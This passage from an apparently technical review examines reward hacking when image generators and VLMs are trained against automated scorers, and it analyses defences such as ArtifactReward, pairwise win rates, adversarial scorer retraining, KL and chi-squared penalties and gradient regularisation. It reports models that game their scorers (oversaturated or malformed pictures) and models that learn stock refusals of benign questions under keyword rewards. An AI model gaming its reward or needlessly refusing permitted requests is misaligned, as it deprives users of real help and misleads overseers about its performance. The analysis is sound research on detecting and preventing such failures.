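Hong and colleagues' remedy was to add a scorer for the missing property. ArtifactReward is an ordinary open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. The question asks whether the picture contains artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

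If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers left the VLM's weights alone and used about 200 labelled pictures, some clean and some malformed, to improve the question:

1. Start with a simple question about whether anything in the picture looks unrealistic.
2. Run the VLM on the labelled pictures and collect the ones it gets wrong.
3. Have a language model reflect on samples of these errors and rewrite the question.
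4. Keep the versions under which the VLM assigns the highest probability to the correct labels, and repeat from step 2.

One of the resulting questions includes instructions for the VLM to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 on the pairs may be somewhat inflated, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept those pairs separate from the pictures used to choose the question.

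They then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and to the T2I-R1 reward, which combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a VLM that answers questions about the picture. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts often require knowledge. For example, the correct picture for a prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival shows mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture, and the total score is weighted 70 percent for consistency with the prompt, 20 percent for realism and 10 percent for aesthetics.

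| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

Every trained version of the 1B model scored at least 0.329, against 0.278 for the untrained model, even though training had also produced oversaturated colours and malformed objects. The model improved on average in the same runs in which it exploited the scorer, so a higher benchmark score does not rule out reward hacking. On EvalAlign's narrower test of faithfulness, which rates how accurately a picture matches reality, the 1B model scored slightly lower after training on HPS or ORM (0.757 and 0.756, against 0.764 before).

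The 7B model started higher, but HPS training made it worse on WISE too. Its aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency also dropped. This fits the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, in which the model ends up worse than it was before training.

Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE score in every case, mainly by improving realism. For the 1B model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours became less extreme. Faithfulness on EvalAlign rose from 0.757 to 0.930.

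Still, ArtifactReward is also a proxy. It rated the malformed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for longer could learn to produce more pictures like those 39. The generator could also exploit the instruction to ignore deliberate styles by making malformed objects look like artistic choices. The study gives no sign that this happened, but WISE, EvalAlign and the third benchmark it used all rely on AI judges. A stronger test would have people inspect the pictures that ArtifactReward rates highest after long training.

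### Rewarding pairwise wins

Wang and colleagues changed how a score becomes a reward. Many recent image generators learn through an algorithm called GRPO. It produces a group of pictures for one prompt, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

As in DDPO, training then makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

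Scorers often give pictures from the same prompt nearly identical scores. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as large as if the scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking they saw. They found that training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

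The Pref-GRPO method has a VLM compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Using win rates doesn't remove the amplification in the way the explanation suggests. If the VLM ranks the four pictures in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the same formula gives the same advantages as before. Win rates do limit how much an extreme score can raise a picture's advantage. If the top picture had scored 0.320, its advantage would have been 1.73 with raw scores, but it stays at 1.34 with win rates. Once a picture wins all its comparisons, exploiting the scorer further doesn't increase its advantage within that group. Close comparisons may also be easier to judge correctly than absolute scores, as Wang and colleagues argue.

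In one experiment, they kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but converted its scores into win rates. This alone substantially reduced the drift toward dark pictures. But it raised the result on their own benchmark only from 63.6 to 64.3, while switching to a VLM trained to compare pictures raised it to 69.5, so most of the benchmark gain came from the new scorer.

Pref-GRPO also tolerated random mistakes well. Reversing one in ten comparisons at random lowered the result only to 67.9. This test did not cover a consistent bias, such as a preference for darker pictures, which a generator could exploit.

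The extra comparisons slow down scoring. With 8 pictures per group, there are 28 pairs to compare, and scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 pictures, there are 120 pairs, and scoring took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Retraining the scorer during training

The scorers in all these experiments stay fixed while the generator learns to exploit them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the scorer as well. Their method, Adv-GRPO, works with a set of reference pictures that the researchers treat as good. They start with PickScore, another version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, and compare its average score for the generator's pictures with its average for the references. If the generator's pictures score higher, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain part of the scorer to minimise

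$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,[\log(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}}))].$$

The loss falls when reference pictures score close to 1 and generated ones close to 0. If the generator has been earning reward with garish colours that the references lack, the scorer learns to give those colours lower scores. FuRL did something similar for robot arms by retraining its score on the policy's failures.

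Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Adv-GRPO and compared the results with those of Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO with a fixed scorer. Both methods raised PickScore from 21.70 to almost the same level, 22.78 and 22.82. But when 12 people compared the pictures, they preferred Adv-GRPO's for image quality 70 percent of the time. This is better evidence than most of the studies above offer, because people judged the images and the two methods had nearly equal scores.

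Adv-GRPO's pictures still showed some of PickScore's bias. They won 72.6 percent of comparisons with the original generator's pictures on aesthetics but tended to lose on image quality. The researchers then replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general vision model, and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell reference pictures from generated ones. People preferred pictures from the generator trained with this reward to the original generator's on aesthetics, image quality and match with the prompt.

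The scorer in this version learns to recognise the reference pictures rather than good pictures in general. Mao and colleagues made those references with another image generator, Qwen-Image. If Qwen-Image sometimes draws a hand with six fingers, the scorer's positive examples will include six-fingered hands, and little in its training teaches it to penalise them.

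## KL penalties: limiting how far training can move the model

Mao and colleagues repeatedly retrained their scorer so that the generator could not keep exploiting the same weaknesses. A more common defence leaves the scorer unchanged and limits how far training can move the generator from the reference model, the model before reinforcement learning. The idea is that scores are most reliable on the kind of output the reference model produces, and that many exploits are outputs it would almost never produce.

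The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible outputs $x$. It is 0 if the two models produce every output equally often. If the policy always produces one picture that the reference model produced one time in a thousand, it is $\log 1000$, or 6.9. A KL penalty multiplies this number by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts it from the reward.

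### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without a KL penalty. It is a flow-matching model, which turns noise into a picture step by step like a diffusion model, but the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, so the researchers added fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall range of pictures the same. They applied GRPO to groups of 24 pictures per prompt. Generating the training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

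The added noise also makes the penalty easy to compute. Each step now draws from a bell curve, and the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance. If the reference model predicts 0.50 for one number in the image, the trained model predicts 0.53, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, that number adds $0.03^2/(2 \cdot 0.10^2) = 0.045$ to the KL divergence.

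The researchers used three rewards: the GenEval object checks, the PickScore preference model, and a text reward that compares the lettering in the picture with the requested words. Only PickScore is a VLM's alignment score, since the other two apply fixed rules to what a detector or text reader finds. To check for reward hacking, they generated pictures from a separate set of prompts and scored them with models that included DeQA, a VLM that rates visible distortion and damaged texture.

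| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
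| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

With GenEval as the reward, the versions trained with and without the KL penalty both reached 0.95, but only the one without it lost much image quality. The text reward gave a similar result. This is about as clear a success as any defence in these cases has had, although the quality scores all come from models, not people.

When the model was trained on PickScore without the penalty, every quality score rose, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this. The evidence comes from sample pictures, because none of the quality scores measures variety. Liu and colleagues suspect that quality seemed to hold up because PickScore overlaps with the scores they used to check it.

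The penalty's main drawback was that it slowed early training, and the model took longer to match the reward of the unpenalised version. The researchers also had to tune $\beta$, settling on 0.04 for GenEval and text and 0.01 for PickScore. Even then, some prompts occasionally led to reward hacking.

### Green rabbits and whiskey

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, had used a KL penalty on an image generator two years earlier. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Ideally the penalty would compare how likely the trained and original models are to produce each finished picture, but, as in DDPO, those probabilities are impractical to compute. The researchers proved that the KL divergence between finished pictures is never larger than the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, and penalised that sum instead. This is stricter than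 necessary, because it also penalises the trained model for reaching the same picture through different denoising steps.

On the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", a model trained without the penalty could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score were high. Training with the penalty on 183 varied prompts raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged (from 5.31 to 5.35), but that experiment had no run without the penalty for comparison.

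Staying close to the reference model isn't always desirable. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Training on ImageReward taught it to draw flowers. A strong enough KL penalty would have prevented this improvement.

### What the penalty does to the best policy

For a given prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise

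$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)R(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the proxy reward and the probabilities $\pi(x)$ must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a term $\lambda\left(\sum_x \pi(x) - 1\right)$ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(x)$, and set the result to zero:

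$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(x)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + R(x)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled.

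Control theorists knew this formula by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about good outputs and the reward as evidence that updates it.

$Z$ cancels when comparing two outputs:

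$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(R(x_1)-R(x_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model produces an honest picture with probability 0.1 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The scorer gives the honest picture 0.8 and the exploit 1.0. The honest picture starts out 100 times more likely than the exploit, and training multiplies that ratio by $e^{-0.2/\beta}$. In the table, all other pictures have a reward of 0.5.

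| $\beta$ | Honest picture | Exploit | All others | Which is likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | Honest, 100 times |
| 0.1 | 66% | 5% | 29% | Honest, about 13 times |
| 0.043 | 50% | 50% | under 1% | About equal |
| 0.02 | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | Exploit, about 220 times |

The break-even value of $\beta$ is the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting ratio, $0.2/\log 100 = 0.043$. Reducing $\beta$ by a factor of five turns a policy that mostly behaves well into one that almost always exploits the scorer. Developers can't calculate the break-even value in advance because they don't know the exploit's reward or how often the reference model produces the exploit. Values of $\beta$ are also hard to compare across experiments, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and GRPO rescales the rewards in each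 group.

The penalty depends on how rare a picture is under the reference model, not on whether it is correct. If the generator rarely draws exactly six turtles, a correct picture of six turtles could have the same reference probability (0.001) and reward (1.0) as the exploit, and the formula would treat the two alike. An exploit that is already common under the reference model incurs only a small penalty. In the *CriticHack* experiments, too, distance from the starting policy did not reveal that robots were opening the wrong drawer.

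### Loosening the penalty

Several image-training methods try to reduce the penalty's drawbacks. *GARDO* penalises only the most suspicious pictures and from time to time replaces its reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It argues that a fixed reference falls further behind as the policy improves, until the penalty dominates training.

Replacing the reference during training can weaken the penalty. By the formula, if training reaches the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ and that policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R/0.1}$ again. Five such rounds are equivalent to training once with $\beta = 0.02$, where the policy favors the exploit. *GARDO* nevertheless reports a reduction in reward hacking, perhaps because real training stops short of the optimum or because its penalty targets suspicious pictures.

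The penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the reference model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that image generators usually rely on guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the prompt's influence, and that a reference without guidance can pull the trained model toward poor pictures. It uses a guided reference and adjusts the penalty according to each picture's reward.

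A light KL penalty can also help when a model is trained on several reward models at once. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model this way, and a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2. The model also ended with a better result on GenEval2 and no loss on any single reward. But a penalty may not be the best way to preserve variety. In *iADD* (2026), a penalty like DPOK's made an image generator more resistant to reward hacking, but a different training method without a penalty achieved a better combination of reward and variety.

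### How true reward rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model on each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

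The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and by 148 it is back to zero, so all the improvement has gone. Larger proxies gave a higher peak, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

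How much KL divergence is safe depends on the training method. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many answers instead of using reinforcement learning, the peak and the decline both came at much smaller divergences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe divergence depends on the data behind the scorer. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the true gain grows roughly as

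$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model adds no true gain and risks overoptimisation. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies closely matched this. Because the threshold grows only logarithmically with $M$, extra data helps slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6 and the best possible gain by only about 11 percent.

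### Is a penalty the same as stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images. Their penalised model matched the unpenalised model's GenEval score without losing image quality. Stopping the unpenalised training early would have preserved quality but left the score lower.

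The difference in rewards may explain this. GenEval gives sharp and distorted pictures the same reward if both contain the right objects. When two rewards are equal, the exponential factor in the formula is 1, so the best policy keeps the reference model's preference for sharp pictures. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective preserves that preference. The OpenAI proxies were meant to predict the gold model's full score, so their errors were more often overrated answers than missing requirements. A penalty does less to prevent overrated answers, because the reward pushes the policy towards them. If this explanation is right, KL penalties are better at preserving qualities the reward doesn't measure than at correcting for errors in what it does measure.

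### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that training can go badly wrong even when the KL divergence is small, if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential function of its size.

Their proof uses a policy that behaves like the reference model almost all the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous undeserved reward. Suppose it produces an output with a reward of at least $t$ in a fraction $1/t$ of cases. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were under the reference model. Here are two invented cases, where rewards above $t$ have a reference probability of $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed):

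| Reward $t$ | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the reward has a light tail, the same gain in average reward always requires a KL divergence of about 1. If it has a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks toward zero, so a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference model. Its true performance stays about the same as the reference model's, because almost all its outputs are the same. The formula for the best policy also fails, since $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

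Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps increasing true value if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to it. But they think errors and true value are probably related in practice, which could explain why the OpenAI researchers saw true reward fall.

Tests of two open reward models for language found mostly light tails in the rewards, not heavy ones. The tests also included a search for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best input from that search in 1 percent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

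For many VLM rewards, this particular failure is impossible. Cosine similarity and the probability of "yes" can't exceed 1, so no single picture can earn an enormous reward. A reward model trained on preferences may have no such limit. But even a bounded reward can be exploited. In the example with the honest picture, no reward exceeded 1, and training with a weak penalty still favored the exploit.

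### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for two changes to the standard penalty. They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right).$$

KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. If training raises both pictures from the earlier example to a probability of 0.5, the exploit's probability rises by a factor of 500 and the honest picture's by a factor of 5. The exploit then adds about four times as much to the KL divergence as the honest picture does, but about 125 times as much to chi-squared.

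They also compare how often the two policies end up in each situation, instead of comparing the policies' choices of action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each dose looked normal, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for a robot.

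This method guarantees that the true reward improves if the gain in proxy reward is large enough compared with the divergence. The guarantee requires that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and that the new policy only does things the reference policy sometimes does.

The researchers tested five environments, using the best penalty strength they found for each. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the reference policy, −73.4 with an ordinary KL penalty, and −47.6 with their method, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For a language model trained on a reward model, their method scored 16.94, only slightly better than the KL penalty at 16.81. The reference model scored 16.37. None of the five environments used a visual reward.

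### Other approaches from 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption, a correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward, and train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with it. If $P$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, its gain in the worst case is

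$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, $P = 1.5$ and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the worst case is a gain of 0.41. A policy with the same proxy reward but a divergence of 9 could lose 0.36. The method had better worst-case results than the one in *Correlated Proxies* across five environments. However, the designer must choose $r$, and the guarantee fails if the true correlation is lower than the chosen value.

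Gradient regularisation drops the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge may accept a wrong answer only when it has a particular format. If true quality changes gradually, very different scores for two nearly identical answers are a sign that the scorer is wrong about at least one of them. The researchers therefore penalise the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward flatter regions where small changes in the output affect the score less.

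This did better than a KL penalty in their language-model experiments, which used a reward model, rule-based maths rewards and an AI judge. They also found that periodically updating the reference model led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards, which is some evidence that such updates are less risky in practice than the formula implies.

But Ackermann and colleagues don't show that their method avoids regions where the score is flat but wrong, and some visual exploits may lie in such regions. If a scorer gives strong colours higher scores in general, a slightly different oversaturated picture will also score well, so there is no sharp peak to avoid.

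*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that filters the experience a policy learns from. Before using a new step of experience, the method forecasts the results of training with and without it. It rates both results using a frozen copy of what the agent has learned so far about rewards and future returns, and discards the step if including it would lower the rating. An agent that already values finishing a task can therefore reject experience that would teach it to abandon the task for an easier source of reward. The method reduced reward hacking in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks while the agents kept improving at the intended task.

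None of these three studies trained a policy on a VLM's score. The filter could work especially poorly with such a score, because it relies on the agent having learned sensible values before finding the exploit. If the VLM has scored a behaviour too highly from the start, the frozen estimate will probably be too high as well, and the filter will let the behaviour through.

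## Visual question answering with automated checks on the answer

A VLM can also be the system being trained. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve VLMs at answering questions about pictures, and they often compute the reward with simple automatic checks, such as whether an answer contains certain words. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such checks on Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models exploited the rewards despite a KL penalty.

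Most of the experiments use safety questions. The model receives a picture and a request, and it should help with benign requests and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned to imitate reference answers from a larger Qwen model, then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, 36 percent of them risky. The test set had 320 questions. A second version of the training and test sets added ambiguous questions, with low or medium risk.

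### Three rewards

The simplest reward, R1, depends mainly on whether the model refuses. A program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and gives these points:

| Question | Refusal | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

R1 also subtracts 0.01 per word and 0.3 for heavy repetition, and adds 0.1 if the answer has more than five words. It never checks whether an answer is correct.

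The model doesn't receive the risk label that R1 uses. If it gives a question a probability $p$ of being risky and $1-p$ of being benign, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above one third. Since 36 percent of the training questions were risky, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best by refusing everything.

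R2 gives less weight to refusals and adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. A response with 36 percent of those words earns 1.8 points, while a needless refusal with only 4 percent earns 0.6. R2 also stops favouring refusal on ambiguous questions, but it still doesn't use the picture.

R3 adds a check on visual evidence. Before training, a large Qwen model listed about 19 visible items for each picture. R3 gives up to 0.75 points for mentioning these items and subtracts up to 1.6 for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. Naming a listed object therefore raises the reward even if it is irrelevant to the question. A correct observation counts as a hallucination if its wording appears in neither source.

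A second version of R3 replaces the word lists with a VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, which checks whether the picture supports the response. A supported response adds 1 point, a partly supported one adds 0.25, and an unsupported one subtracts 1.

### The newly rewarded failure rate

To measure hacking, Yao and colleagues used the same Qwen3-VL-235B as an oracle, a stand-in for ground truth. The oracle receives the picture, the question, the risk label, the reference answer and the model's response, and labels the response as hacking if, for example, the model refused needlessly or gave a generic answer. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label.

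Some of those failures may have existed before reinforcement learning. The newly rewarded failure rate is meant to separate them out by counting only responses that earn more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(\text{after}) > r(\text{before})\big).$$

Here are ten invented benign questions, scored with R1:

| Questions | Before | After | Change in reward | Hacking after? |
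|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Useful answer, 90 words | Generic answer, 10 words | +0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | Needless refusal, 40 words | Needless refusal, 10 words | +0.30 | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | Useful answer, 90 words | Useful answer, 60 words | +0.30 | No |
| 6 | Needless refusal | The same refusal | 0 | Yes |
| 7 to 10 | Useful answer | The same answer | 0 | No |

Four of the ten responses hack the reward, so the reward hacking rate is 40 percent. The reward rose on questions 1 to 5, and three of those five responses hack it, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 60 percent. The second rate correctly excludes question 6, because the model already had that failure before training and training did not reward it further.

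But question 3 is also an inherited failure, and the measure counts it because it doesn't check whether the earlier response had failed. If the responses to questions 1 and 2 had been generic from the start, only longer, neither rate would change, yet training would have created no failures. A newly rewarded failure rate above the reward hacking rate shows only that gains in reward are concentrated on failures, though Yao and colleagues treat it as confirmation that training creates them. A stricter measure would count only questions where the earlier response had passed.

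Under R1, refusing a benign question that the model used to answer lowers the reward by 3 points. A response would have to be about 300 words shorter to make up for that, but training capped responses at 256 tokens. On the questions without ambiguous cases, new refusals of benign requests therefore can't explain much of the newly rewarded failure rate under R1, unless the program missed the refusals. More likely explanations are answers that became shorter and vaguer, and stock refusals of risky requests that the oracle marked as hacking. When all eight attempts in a GRPO group answer a benign question, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO amplifies such small differences.

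### Larger models and better rewards

The hacking rate fell as the trained model got larger. These experiments kept the reward the same, whereas the CLIP experiments varied the size of the scorer.

| Model size | R1 | R2 | R3 with word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The oracle also rated each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. Under R1, the rating fell for 54.9 percent of the 32B model's responses, and the average fell by 0.64 points. These ratings are better evidence of harm from training than the newly rewarded failure rate, because they compare the responses directly. Under R2, the average rose at every model size, but the rating still fell for 26.4 percent of the 32B model's responses.

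The 54.9 percent figure is much higher than the 18.3 percent hacking rate partly because it counts any drop in rating, however small. A bias in the oracle toward detailed answers may also contribute. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested VLM judges against human preferences and found that the judges favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 41 to 59 percentage points lower in those cases. Removing the picture had little effect, and GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent. R1 encourages short answers, so a judge that favours detail would tend to rate them lower even when they are adequate.

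Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate to 48.1 percent under R1 and 30.6 percent under R2. Of the two, only R1 directly rewards refusing such questions, so the refusal bonus can't fully explain the increase.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward. Regardless of the question or picture, the reward gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for long responses.

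GRPO had a hacking rate of 48 to 53 percent across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and RLOO had a rate of 67 to 68 percent. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell with model size, from 67.2 percent at 2B to 48.5 percent at 4B and 45.5 percent at 8B, the lowest rate of all.

RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other attempts in the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

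where $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt in eight hits the exact refusal and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage is only 2.65, and it would still be 2.65 if the refusal earned 50 points. This supports Yao and colleagues' explanation that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards.

The paper credits DAPO's improvement to its separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. But it lists only one limit, 0.2, so it is unclear whether the two limits differed in this experiment.

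They recommend GRPO when developers are unsure of a reward. However, the stock refusal earns the highest reward under all three algorithms, and GRPO was the slowest to raise its reward in the 2B runs. Longer training might have closed the gap. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, as Zhang and colleagues did with image generators, would help show whether GRPO resists the exploit or just learns it more slowly.

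### Checking visual evidence with words or with a VLM

With word lists, R3 produced more hacking than R2 at all four model sizes. The difference at 2B was about seven responses out of 320, which could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a difference in the same direction at every size. Similar word-based rewards have failed in medicine. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows that a reward for mentioning the right clinical terms in a chest X-ray report can give a high score to an incoherent string of medical keywords.

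With the VLM judge, R3 reduced hacking from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence checks help only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but they tested the word lists on safety questions and the VLM judge on questions about charts:

| Task | R2 | R3 with word lists | R3 with VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions, 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% | not tested |
| Chart questions | 10.0% | not tested | 8.5% |

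The difference could therefore come from the task. A chart has definite values to read, while a good answer to a safety question may not need to mention much of the picture. Yao and colleagues don't give the size of the chart test set, but if it also had 320 questions, the improvement would be about five responses.

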